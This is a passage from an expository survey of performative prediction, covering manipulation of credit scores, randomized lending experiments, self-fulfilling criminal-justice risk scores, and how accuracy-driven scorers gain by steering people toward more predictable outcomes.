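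A simplified version of the problem shows why such a method puts less weight on behavior that is easy to change. Suppose the formula adds w points for each unit of some behavior, a point is worth one shilling to the participant, and changing the behavior by d units costs her kd²/2 shillings. Her best choice is d = w/k, which adds w²/k points to her score. If k were the same for everyone, all scores would rise equally and keep the same order. But if w is 4, people with a k of 1 gain 16 points and people with a k of 4 gain 4, so two participants with the same income but different costs end up 12 points apart. Halving w uses half as much of the information in the behavior but reduces that gap to 3 points, removing three quarters of the distortion.

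In the experiment, the weights that accounted for manipulation outperformed the standard ones, even when participants could see the formula. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) notes that participants who saw the weights tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. When they had only limited information about the formula, they often did not move in the right direction.

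The participants could hardly raise their incomes in response to an app, so their responses were gaming. Real borrowers can become more creditworthy, sometimes with little effort, such as by setting up automatic payments. A lender that gave less weight to everything easy to change would also weaken the reward for these improvements.

### Does a high interest rate cause default?

A bank's own records cannot show how many defaults its higher prices cause. Two experiments avoid the problem by setting interest rates at random.

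For *Observing Unobservables* (2009), Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African lender that typically charged 200 percent a year. The lender mailed loan offers at various rates to about 58,000 former customers with good repayment records. After applying, some learned that their rate would be lower than the letter had said. Some also learned that they would get the lower rate on further loans for a year if they kept up their payments. Because they heard this only after applying, it could affect whether they repaid but not who applied.

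Among the 4,348 people who borrowed, the interest rate on the current loan made little difference to default. Most of the eight estimates showed more default at higher rates, but only one was even marginally significant. By that estimate, cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point would reduce the share of months in arrears by about 3 percent. The promise of cheaper future loans had a clearer effect, reducing default by 13 to 21 percent.

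A credit score offers a similar reward, since people who repay can expect better terms later. It may prevent some defaults by giving borrowers a good record to protect. People with poor records presumably have less to protect, but the experiment could not test this because all its participants had repaid well in the past.

Castellanos and colleagues analyzed a much larger experiment in Mexico. A bank offered a credit card aimed at people with little or no credit history. It randomly assigned 144,000 cardholders an annual interest rate of 15, 25, 35 or 45 percent and a minimum monthly payment of 5 or 10 percent of the debt. These terms lasted 26 months, during which 19 percent of customers with the highest rate and the lower minimum payment defaulted.

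| Change | Effect on default | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of 15% instead of 45% | −2.5 points | 26 months |
| The same, among the newest customers | No detectable effect | 26 months |
| Minimum payment of 10% instead of 5% | +0.8 points | 26 months |
| Loss of a formal job | +7.6 points | 18 months |

Mexican central bank regulators had expected the lower rate to reduce default by 8.6 points within 18 months. The actual reduction over that period was about one point, so losing a job had about seven times the effect. (The job-loss figure comes from comparing workers whose employers downsized with others, since nobody could assign job losses at random.)

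Castellanos and colleagues found that losing 1,000 pesos over 18 months raised default by 0.36 to 0.51 points, whether the loss came from higher interest, a larger minimum payment or a lost job. High interest rates did push people into default, but the average cardholder owed less than 2,000 pesos, so the extra interest was seldom enough to matter. This suggests that rates could matter more for car loans and mortgages, which take a much larger share of a household's income.

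The newest customers defaulted twice as often as the longest-standing ones, yet the rate made no difference to them. Castellanos and colleagues suggest that the newest customers valued the card more because they had fewer other ways to borrow. If so, the price effect was weakest among the customers a lender would consider riskiest, the opposite of what one would expect from the bank example.

These results can be compared with other studies using the elasticity, the percentage change in default for each 1 percent change in the interest rate. In Mexico it was 0.20. In the invented example that opened the discussion of performative prediction, a bank's higher price raised default from 10 to 15 percent. At an elasticity of 0.20, the bank would have to raise its rate from 20 percent to about 70 percent to have that effect. But Castellanos and colleagues list other estimates from 0.01 to 2.2,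 and at 2.2 a rise from 20 to just under 25 percent would be enough. The effect can be small even when the elasticity is high. One estimate of 1.8 comes from a Mexican microlender whose default rate was below 1 percent, so even a large proportional change would amount to a fraction of a percentage point.

The Mexican result also suggests roughly how strong the feedback from predictions to defaults might be. A lender that makes one-year loans, loses everything on a default and needs to break even has to charge about 1.5 percentage points more interest if its predicted default rate rises from 19 to 20 percent. In Mexico, each extra point of interest added about 0.08 points of default. Raising the prediction by one point would then raise actual default by about 0.13 points, roughly half the quarter point in the earlier example with two groups of borrowers. With the smaller figure, the stable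 model in that example would predict a default rate of 63.8 percent for group A instead of 66, compared with 62 percent if prices had no effect.

Being refused credit may matter more than paying a high price for it. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that defaulting on the card reduced a customer's chance of having a new formal loan a year later by 65 percentage points. Informal loans in Mexico cost an average of 291 percent a year, 86 percentage points more than formal ones. Someone who loses access to banks may therefore face a much larger price rise than any tested in the experiment.

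### When a loan helps the borrower

Refusing a loan can also protect someone who would probably have defaulted. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of this tradeoff. In their simulations, a borrower's score rises by 75 points if she repays and falls by 150 if she defaults. If p is the probability that she repays, her expected change is

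75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if p is greater than two thirds. The lender has its own threshold. It breaks even at a repayment probability of four fifths if a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan, and at ten elevenths, or about 91 percent, if a default costs it ten times what it earns. In the table, a profit of 1 is what the lender earns from one repaid loan.

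| Chance of repayment | Expected change in score | Expected profit, default costs 4 | Expected profit, default costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −15 | −1.00 | −3.40 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.50 | −2.30 |
| 85% | +41.25 | +0.25 | −0.65 |
| 95% | +63.75 | +0.75 | +0.45 |

A borrower with a 70 percent chance of repaying would gain from a loan on average, but neither lender would give her one. At 85 percent, only the lender with the lower default cost would lend to her. At 60 percent, both lenders would refuse her, which protects her score. Liu and colleagues proved that if every loan a lender finds profitable also raises the borrower's expected score, then maximizing profit never lowers a group's average score. The lender may still make fewer loans than would be best for the group.

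They then considered a rule requiring the lender to approve the same share of Black and white applicants. Using American credit scores from 2003 and the default cost of 4, they found that the lender would make so many loans to Black applicants with a low chance of repaying that the group's average score would fall. With the default cost of 10, the average did not fall under this rule, because the lender approved fewer people to begin with.

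The condition that protects borrowers can fail when loans are very expensive. If a lender charges 100 percent interest on a one-year loan and loses only the principal on a default, it earns as much from a repayment as it loses from a default, ignoring its other costs. It can therefore expect to profit from anyone with more than a 50 percent chance of repaying. A borrower with a 60 percent chance would get the loan, but their credit score would fall by 15 points on average. The model also leaves out any effect of the interest rate on repayment, and it uses the credit score as a measure of the borrower's well-being, so someone who repays only by skipping meals counts as a success.

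### Why lenders don't simply maximize accuracy

Lenders use predictions of default to make money, but an accurate prediction does not identify the most profitable customers. A cardholder who carries a $3,000 balance for five years at 24 percent interest pays $3,600 in interest and still owes $3,000. Another cardholder pays her bill in full every month and pays no interest. If neither will ever default, a perfect predictor of default gives both the same score, but the bank earns much more from the one who stays in debt. The bank therefore has a reason to keep her borrowing, for example by raising her limit or keeping her minimum payment low.

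In the Mexican experiment, the interest rate that was best for accuracy seems to have differed from the one that was best for profit. When the experiment ended, the bank returned everyone to its standard terms, a rate of about 55 percent and a minimum payment of 4 percent. A rough calculation suggests it did so because the lower rate was less profitable. Average debt was about 1,500 pesos, so charging 15 percent instead of 45 would have cost the bank about 975 pesos of interest per customer over 26 months. The lower rate prevented 2.5 defaults per 100 customers. Even if each default had cost the bank the full credit limit of about 11,800 pesos, preventing them would have saved less than 300 pesos per customer.

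A scorer interested only in accuracy would have preferred the lower interest rate. If it predicted the average default rate for everyone, its squared error would have been 0.138 at the lower interest rate, with 16.5 percent of customers defaulting, and 0.154 at the higher one, with 19 percent defaulting. In this case, greater accuracy would have accompanied cheaper credit and fewer defaults, but the higher interest rate was more profitable.

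Doubling the minimum payment increased default during the experiment, probably because some customers couldn't afford the higher payments. In the years after the bank restored its standard terms, however, customers who had faced the higher minimum had a cumulative default rate about one percentage point lower, possibly because they had built up less debt.

### Credit scores outside lending

Many American insurers use credit records to price car insurance, though California, Hawaii and Massachusetts forbid it. A driver with no accidents can pay more because she missed credit card payments, and driving more carefully will not remove the surcharge. Some landlords and employers check credit records too. In *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings*, the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas (2017) calls these practices "off-label" uses, a medical term for prescribing a drug to treat a condition that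 regulators have not approved it for.

Using credit scores outside lending gives a bad score more ways to cause the default it predicts. A higher insurance premium leaves less money for debts, just as a higher interest rate does. A lost job offer could do far more damage, judging by how strongly job loss affected default in Mexico. Someone who lost her job could miss payments, and the resulting mark on her credit record could make it harder to find another.

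American evidence suggests this last loop is weak. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, studied what happened when credit bureaus removed old bankruptcies from people's records, as the law requires after a set number of years. Borrowing rose substantially, but employment and earnings barely changed. The bankruptcies helped predict whether people would repay their debts, but not how well they did their jobs.

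## Risk scores in criminal justice and the outcomes they help cause

American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to hold before trial, what sentence to impose and how closely to supervise people afterward. A high score could help cause the crime it predicts if it leads a judge to impose more time in custody and that time makes the defendant more likely to offend later.

### What the tools predict

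Judges who use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) see it at a defendant's bail hearing. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes its three scores. Two rate the risks of a missed court date and a new crime, each on six levels, and the third is a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with local conditions, such as how much misbehavior the jurisdiction will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires a promise to return but no upfront payment. The same scores can therefore lead to different recommendations in different places.

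COMPAS, a commercial tool from Equivant, predicts reoffending, and some courts consult it at sentencing. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS works, though attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a weighted sum. Stevenson and Doleac (2023, *Online Appendix*) count 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing.

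These tools are usually said to predict "recidivism," which suggests a new crime, but researchers mostly measure new arrests or convictions, which depend on the police as well as the person. Suppose that in each of two neighborhoods, half of the people whom courts release commit a new offense. If the police arrest 20 percent of these offenders in one neighborhood and 40 percent in the other, the rearrest rates are 10 and 20 percent. A high score could widen such a gap. If it leads to closer supervision, officers will notice more of what the person does, and the recorded rate will rise even if the behavior stays the same. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that predict missed court dates, which a court can count without the police.

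The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. Stevenson and Doleac calculated an AUC of only 0.579 for the tool that Virginia used at sentencing for nonviolent felonies, and a machine-learning model they built from richer data reached 0.591. They attribute the low figures to how similar the people scored were, as all of them had committed low-level offenses.

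### The argument that scores help cause crime

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024), in *Making a Murderer*, imagine an 18-year-old called Tyler who is arrested for possessing drugs he meant to sell. He has no criminal record, but a tool rates him as high risk, so the judge rules out probation and sends him to prison for five years. A cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man during a robbery. The tool predicted violence correctly, but Tyler would never have joined the gang if he had been given probation.

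Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A high score can make a court more likely to lock someone up, or to do so for longer.
2. Time in custody can make a person more likely to offend afterward.
3. A high score can therefore help produce the offense it predicts.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer Tyler's case as proof that this could happen, and do not claim to have found a real one. Their main example for the first premise is Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. The report prepared for his sentencing contained high COMPAS scores and a warning not to use them to decide on probation or the severity of the sentence. The judge nevertheless cited the scores when he ruled out probation. After Loomis objected, the court replied that it would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point out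 that this doesn't show what the court would have done if the scores had been low. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS as one factor among many.

The judge in the Loomis case gave the risk score as a reason for his decision, but he also cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision, either of which might have been enough to lead to the same decision. Finding out how often scores change decisions requires many cases and some way of knowing what judges would have decided without the scores.

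### Do judges follow the scores?

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. The Intercept (2020), citing research by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points over the following months. By early 2016 more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of such tools depend heavily on how judges use them.

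The evidence from Virginia bears more directly on the first premise, because some defendants there got harsher sentences. The state introduced its tool for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s, and defendants who scored below a cutoff received a recommendation against jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Across all nonviolent cases, total incarceration barely changed, because judges had shifted it from people with low scores to people with high ones.

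Yet judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to spare someone from custody, and the share fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent later. One Virginia judge, when other researchers asked about the tool, said, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score. Being young raises a defendant's risk score, although courts have long considered youth a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised the incarceration rate of young defendants by 15 points relative to older ones, compared with the actual rise of about 4 points.

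In the only randomized field trial so far, which covered 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2020) analyzed preliminary data from the trial and concluded that the tool's recommendations might be needlessly severe unless one considers a new crime very harmful. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but their decisions were no better or worse than those made without it at separating people who went on to reoffend from people who didn't.

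The 70 percent figure is a poor measure of influence, since a judge who would have set a signature bond anyway also counts as following the tool. The comparison of error rates is more informative, though still indirect. If the PSA had changed a large share of decisions, the error rates would probably have changed too, unless the good and bad changes canceled out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this trial and the wider literature that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on judges.

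The first premise is therefore true of some defendants, at least in Virginia, but the effect is small because judges can ignore the score. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, note that states have made the tools advisory. Slobogin (2023), in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, proposes instead that the results of well-validated tools should dictate pretrial outcomes in most cases, because they are likely to be more accurate than judges. He expects this to reduce detention substantially, but the first premise would then hold almost by definition for defendants with high scores.

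### Does custody raise later offending?

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen list several ways in which prison could make someone more likely to offend. It separates people from their families, can worsen their mental health, introduces them to other offenders and makes it harder to find work and housing after release. Prison could also make offending less likely, since people can't burgle houses while they are locked up and the experience may deter them from risking another sentence.

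Judges tend to imprison people they consider dangerous, so simply comparing later offending among people who did and didn't go to prison would be misleading. Many researchers instead study courts that assign cases to judges at random. Defendants who get a harsh judge are otherwise similar to those who get a lenient one, so a difference in their later offending probably comes from the sentence. Stevenson and Doleac cite two studies of this kind that found more offending after incarceration and two that did not. A fifth study, which compared people on either side of a cutoff in sentencing guidelines, also found no increase.

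Research on detention before trial is divided too. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson's (2017) study of people facing misdemeanor charges, among others, as evidence that even short stays in jail raise later offending. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), who used differences between bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami, found that detention had no net effect on future crime because it prevented some offenses before trial but increased offending afterward. They also found that detained defendants were more likely to plead guilty. A conviction raises a person's score in any later case, even if their behavior hasn't changed.

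The apparent effect of custody on reoffending depends on whether follow-up starts at the court's decision or at release. Suppose that 30 percent of people who stay free reoffend within three years, and that a year in custody raises the rate to 40 percent in the three years after release. If new offenses are spread evenly over time, about 27 percent of those jailed reoffend within three years of the decision, because they are free for only two of those years. Counting from the decision therefore makes custody appear to reduce reoffending, even though it raises the rate after release.

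Stevenson and Doleac followed people for up to seven years from sentencing, long enough for most nonviolent offenders to have been free for much of that time. People just above Virginia's cutoff were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years, and still 6 points less likely within seven. If custody had a large delayed effect, they should have had fewer new charges at first and more later on. The result goes against the argument that risk scores help cause the offending they predict, and it is the closest thing to a test of that whole argument because it starts with a difference in scores and ends with later offending.

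The evidence isn't conclusive. New convictions, as opposed to charges, did not differ significantly. The effect on charges is also suspiciously large. Only about 6 more people in 100 went to jail or prison above the cutoff, so confining them could not by itself have spared 8 in 100 a new charge. Longer sentences for the others and chance may each explain part of the gap. The comparison covers only people near the cutoff, and Stevenson and Doleac acknowledge that custody could still harm those with higher scores. Tyler, a teenager with no record, may also be unlike the average defendant, though the estimates for defendants under 23 were similar and too imprecise to be significant.

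Contact with the justice system may also change the factors that risk tools measure. *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, describes a study that tracked adolescents and found that each arrest or conviction was followed by more antisocial attitudes and behavior and more antisocial friends. Some tools use these factors to predict reoffending, so an arrest could raise a young person's score even before any new offense.

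### How an arbitrary flag becomes accurate

The evidence for the second premise is mixed, but a hypothetical case can illustrate what a court would see if the premise were true. Two groups of 1,000 defendants are identical except that one group has blue hair, an example Khosrowi and van Basshuysen use. In both groups, 30 percent would reoffend if released. A tool flags the blue-haired defendants for no good reason, the court detains all of them, and detention raises their reoffending rate to 40 percent in the three years after release.

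| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend if released | 300 | 300 |
| Court's decision | Detain | Release |
| Reoffend within three years of release | 400 | 300 |

The flag originally had no predictive value, with an AUC of 0.5. In the new data its AUC is about 0.555, not far below the 0.579 of Virginia's real tool. This doesn't make Virginia's tool arbitrary, but it shows how little false signal can produce an AUC of that size. If the developer retrains the model, it will assign people with blue hair a risk of 40 percent, and a court that detains everyone above 35 percent will keep detaining the same people. Further retraining will change nothing, so the model is stable. The court's files contain 700 people who reoffended, but they don't identify the 100 who did so because of the flag.

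A tool can rank people better without making them more predictable. Before the flag, the best forecast for everyone was 30 percent, with an average squared error of 0.21. Afterward, the best forecast is 40 percent for flagged people and 30 percent for everyone else, and the average error rises to 0.225 because a 40 percent risk is closer to an even chance. The AUC improves while the squared error gets worse, so a developer who tracked only one measure would miss the change in the other.

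Khosrowi and van Basshuysen explain how a false belief could enter a risk tool through old records. Suppose judges once wrongly believed that men were more likely to reoffend than otherwise similar women, and imprisoned them more often. If imprisonment makes people more likely to reoffend, men's reoffending rate will rise. A developer who studies the records decades later will find that sex predicts reoffending and will seem to have a good reason to use it. The tool would then pass a test even on data from before its deployment, because the earlier judges' decisions had already made the false belief come true.

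Khosrowi and van Basshuysen suspect that real tools are open to this error, and they know of none that accounts for any effect of the sentence on reconviction. Equivant's guide acknowledges that a British reconviction scale strongly influenced COMPAS, and the scale's developers wrote that it did not account for any such effect.

The size of the false signal depends on both premises. If judges detain 80 percent of the flagged group and 20 percent of the other, the reoffending rates are 38 and 32 percent, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. At Virginia's cutoff, the score changed the chance of custody by only 6 points. Even if custody raised later offending by 10 points, which the Virginia data contradict, the gap would be 0.6 points, leaving aside differences in sentence length. That would be too small to notice in most courts and would add almost nothing to a tool's accuracy. Under a rule like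 Slobogin's, which would leave judges little room to depart from the tool, the gap could approach 10 points.

The problem is also easier to find when some judges ignore the score. In the 80 and 20 percent case, detained people reoffend at 40 percent and released people at 30 percent, with or without blue hair, so an analyst who compares people who received the same decision will find that blue hair predicts nothing. That comparison is impossible if judges jail every flagged person and nobody else. It can also mislead when some judges depart from the score, because they usually have a reason. If they release the flagged defendants who seem safest, those people will reoffend less for reasons unrelated to avoiding jail.

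### The same data from a harmful tool and a helpful one

Suppose instead that the court had always detained everyone, so that both groups reoffended at 40 percent. It then adopts the tool and releases the people without blue hair, whose rate falls to 30 percent. As in the first case, 400 flagged people and 300 others reoffend, and the AUC rises by the same amount. But here the tool prevented 100 people from reoffending, while in the first case it led 100 people to reoffend.

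Van Amsterdam and colleagues, whose radiotherapy example showed that a model can keep its accuracy while patients die sooner, classify deployments by whether the outcome is good or bad, whether everyone or no one received the treatment before, and whether the AUC rose or fell. Suppose the outcome is bad and only people with high scores now receive the treatment. A rise in the AUC then means that the deployment did harm if no one received the treatment before, and that it helped if everyone did. If the treatment is detention, these are the two histories of the blue-haired defendants. A fall in the AUC means the opposite in each case, so a court that dropped a tool because its accuracy had declined might be dropping one that worked.

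Courts don't fit the scheme exactly, since they have always detained some people and released others, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such mixed policies to future work. The scheme also assumes that a single yes-or-no trait determines who gets the treatment. Still, the example shows that a validation study, which reports how well scores match later arrests, can't establish whether a tool makes people safer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend experiments that give a randomly chosen group of practitioners access to the model. The PSA trial used a similar design but randomized cases instead of practitioners.

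### A duty to explain a tool in its context

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen think developers and courts have a duty to find out how a tool affects the people it scores. They call this standard "explainability-in-context." Most work on explaining AI covers which facts about a person went into a score and how much each one counted. Their standard also covers what the court does with the score and how that affects the person.

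A tool would have to give several predictions for each defendant, such as the chance of reoffending after prison, after probation and after community service. For every defendant in the example, with or without blue hair, it would report 30 percent after release and 40 percent after detention. The judge would see that detention, not hair color, changed the risk. For a committed member of a violent white supremacist group, the predictions might be equally high whatever the sentence, and the judge could be more confident that the risk did not come from prison itself. Defense lawyers could use a difference between the predictions to argue against custody.

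Khosrowi and van Basshuysen raise the objection that such a demanding standard could discourage companies from building the tools and courts from adopting them, and the public would then lose the benefits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation of bail decisions in which an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen answer that they aren't asking for a moratorium. A judge acting on a private hunch can also send someone to prison and so help make the hunch come true, and a hunch is harder to study than a tool that applies the same rule to everyone.

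A harder problem with the standard is that predicting what would happen to one defendant under each sentence requires knowing how custody affects people like her. Researchers with random assignment and thousands of cases still disagree about whether the average effect is positive or negative. A tool that printed "30 percent if released, 40 percent if detained" would imply much more certainty than anyone has, and a judge might give those figures more weight than a single score. Wide ranges would represent the uncertainty better, but they would often overlap and give the judge little guidance.

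Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that good predictions need not lead to good decisions, and that developers should not be allowed to go ahead with a tool unless they can show why it is not harmful. The evidence on custody is so unsettled that few of the tools courts use to justify detention could meet that test today. Most judges could not meet it either, but they would still decide whom to detain, because the test would apply only to developers.

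## Why accuracy can reward making people more predictable

Developers usually defend a risk tool by showing that it predicts well. If the tool influences the people it scores, an organization that wants to minimize error has a reason to change them, even if nobody there set out to.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two sources of accuracy, learning and steering, with an identity. Suppose an organization uses a model φ and is thinking of replacing it with a model θ. Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) stand for the average error θ would make on the data that φ produces. The performative risk of θ, its error on the data it produces itself, is then

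PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on present data, which the organization can reduce by learning. The bracket is the change in that error once the new model has shifted the data. If the organization picks a model because it makes the bracket negative, it is steering. The equation is true by definition, since the first and last terms cancel. It is useful because ordinary machine learning reduces only the first term and treats the bracket as zero.

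To tell which way a scorer would benefit from pushing people, we need to know what kind of data gives a small error, because the identity alone doesn't show the direction.

### The predictability incentive

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work this out for outcomes with only two values, such as repaying a loan or defaulting. They code the outcome, z, as plus one half or minus one half and call its mean p. The probability of repayment is then one half plus p, so a p of 0 is an even chance and a p of 0.3 is 80 percent. If the scorer predicts a mean of q, its expected squared error is

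E[(q − z)²] = (q − p)² + (1/4 − p²)

The first part is the mismatch between the predicted rate and the true one. The second is the variance of the outcome, which equals the average of z² (always 1/4) minus p². This uncertainty remains even when the predicted rate is right. It is largest when repayment and default are equally likely, and falls to zero when everybody repays or nobody does.

A weather forecaster can improve accuracy only by bringing the forecast closer to p, the true probability of the outcome. A scorer whose predictions affect p can also improve accuracy by pushing p toward 0 or 1, which makes the outcome less uncertain. This gain in accuracy is the predictability incentive, and it exists whether or not the people being scored benefit.

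How far the scorer should push depends on how people respond. Tsoy and colleagues assume a straight-line response:

p = αq + (1 − |α|)s

Here s is the mean without any influence, and α is the strength of the response, between −1 and 1. At a strength of 0.2, the repayment rate is four fifths of the rate without influence plus one fifth of the prediction. A lender could produce such a response by giving cheaper loans to people with higher predicted repayment rates.

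Putting this p into the error formula gives

Error = 1/4 + (1 − 2α)q² − 2(1 − |α|)sq

If α is below one half, this is a parabola in q with its lowest point at

q* = (1 − |α|)s / (1 − 2α)

If 80 percent of a group would repay, s is 0.3 and q* is 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.4, which corresponds to a prediction of 90 percent. The table compares this prediction with the accurate one and makes the same comparison for a group in which 20 percent would repay.

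| Would repay without influence | Prediction | Actually repay | Mismatch | Remaining uncertainty | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% (accurate) | 80% | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 80% | 90% (lowest error) | 82% | 0.0064 | 0.1476 | 0.1540 |
| 20% | 20% (accurate) | 20% | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 20% | 10% (lowest error) | 18% | 0.0064 | 0.1476 | 0.1540 |

The scorer exaggerates in both groups and gains the same accuracy from each. In the first group, two more borrowers in a hundred repay, and in the second, two more default. The error does not measure which outcome is better.

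In terms of the identity, a prediction of 90 percent has an error of 0.170 on present data, where 80 percent repay, compared with 0.160 for the accurate prediction. The shift in repayment then lowers the error by 0.016, to 0.154. An analyst would therefore reject the model after testing it on old records but prefer it after testing it on live customers.

Slightly exaggerating a prediction almost always improves accuracy. Raising the prediction for the first group from 80 to 81 percent creates a mismatch of 0.8 points, which is only 0.00006 when squared. But it also raises repayment by 0.2 points, which reduces the remaining uncertainty by 0.0012, about nineteen times as much. The exception is a group with an even chance of repaying, where a small push in either direction hardly changes the uncertainty.

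Larger strengths produce much larger distortions. At 0.2, the best prediction for any group that would repay at a rate of 87.5 percent or more is 100 percent. From 0.5 upward, the best prediction for every group is either 0 or 100 percent, except for a group with an exactly even chance of repaying. Suppose two groups would repay at rates of 51 and 49 percent. At a strength of 0.5, the scorer would predict 100 percent for the first and 0 for the second. Then 75.5 percent of the first group and 24.5 percent of the second would repay, so a two-point difference would become a 51-point one. The scorer's error would drop only from 0.2499 to 0.245, so if accuracy is all that counts, a very small gain in it can justify a large change in people's lives.

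Tsoy and colleagues give a more benign example, in which a company estimates how well its drug works. Because of the placebo effect, patients who expect a drug to work do somewhat better on it. If the drug cures more than half of patients, the estimate with the lowest error overstates its effect, and more patients recover as a result. But the exaggeration may make it harder to tell which drug on the market is best. By the same formula, the company would understate the effect of a drug that cures fewer than half, and fewer of its patients would recover.

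### Measures other than squared error

Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome does best by reporting her true belief. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that all such rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is more certain, so they also reward a forecaster for making it more certain.

Hudson illustrates this with an example by Othman and Sandholm in which the forecaster advises on a decision. In a lending version of the example, a lender is choosing between two repayment plans and wants the one that more borrowers would repay. Half would repay under plan A and a quarter under plan B. The lender pays its forecaster by the log score, the logarithm of the probability she gave to what then happened. If she reports both rates honestly, the lender picks plan A and her expected score is −0.69. If she reports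 plan B's rate honestly but says that only 20 percent would repay under plan A, the lender picks plan B and her expected score rises to −0.56. The lender won't discover the lie because it never tries plan A.

The forecaster here influences outcomes only through the lender's choice and has no effect on how any borrower behaves under a given plan. Many real scores work this way too, since a judge, a doctor or a loan officer usually acts on them. Liu, Raji, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* that deploying such a system amounts to a policy change in how these decision-makers operate.

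### When people do the opposite of what the scorer predicts

Predictions can also be self-negating. Borrowers with good scores might grow careless, and those with bad scores might try harder. With a strength of −0.2, one fifth of the weight in the average goes to the opposite of the prediction, so a prediction of 80 percent pulls repayment toward 20 percent. For the group that would repay at 80 percent without influence, the formulas give:

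| Prediction | Actually repay | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (ignores the response) | 68% | 0.2320 |
| 70% (accurate) | 70% | 0.2100 |
| 67.1% (lowest error) | 70.6% | 0.2089 |

An accurate prediction still exists, as Grunberg and Modigliani would have expected, but the reaction to it moves the chance of repayment closer to even, which makes the outcome harder to predict. The scorer can recover some predictability by understating the rate. This improves accuracy about a fifth as much as exaggerating did when the response was positive.

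Steering also changes people's behavior less in this case. Repayment falls from 80 to 68 percent under the scorer that ignores the response, but only to 70.6 percent under the one that steers. Tsoy and colleagues find this pattern generally for negative responses when outcomes arrive after people have reacted. With positive responses, the pattern reverses. A scorer that starts from an accurate prediction and ignores its influence leaves behavior unchanged, while one that takes its influence into account changes it.

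### Fast updates and long horizons

So far the scorer has been judged on outcomes that come after people respond to its prediction. That suits a drug trial or a loan, which take a long time. Traffic services update their forecasts so often that they may check the latest one before drivers have reacted to it. If a service's only goal is to do well on that check, it can't gain by influencing drivers, and Tsoy and colleagues show that its best forecast is the accurate one.

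The incentive returns when a second round counts. Suppose a scorer that updates this fast makes two predictions about the group with an 80 percent repayment rate, at a strength of 0.2, and gives the second round's error 90 percent of the weight of the first. Its best first prediction is 85.6 percent. This adds 0.0031 to the first round's error, but it raises the repayment rate to 81.1 percent by the second round, which reduces that round's error by 0.0068. The second prediction is 81.1 percent, which is exactly right because there is no later round to influence, so an audit of only that prediction would not reveal that the first was too high.

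A myopic system, one trained only on its immediate result, would have no incentive to make the first prediction too high. But when the immediate result already includes people's response, as it does with a loan, a myopic system has the incentive too.

A predictor that looks further ahead has a stronger incentive to make people more predictable, if the changes in them last. Suppose a group has a long-run repayment rate of 70 percent, and starts each round halfway between its latest rate and that long-run rate. At a strength of 0.2, a lender that cares about only one round of loans would predict 77 percent, and 71 percent would repay. A lender that cares about all future rounds, giving each 90 percent of the weight of the one before, would eventually predict 88 percent, and 76 percent would repay. It accepts a 12-point error in every round because raising repayment in one round also makes later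 rounds more predictable. If changes didn't last from one round to the next, the longer horizon would make no difference to such a lender.

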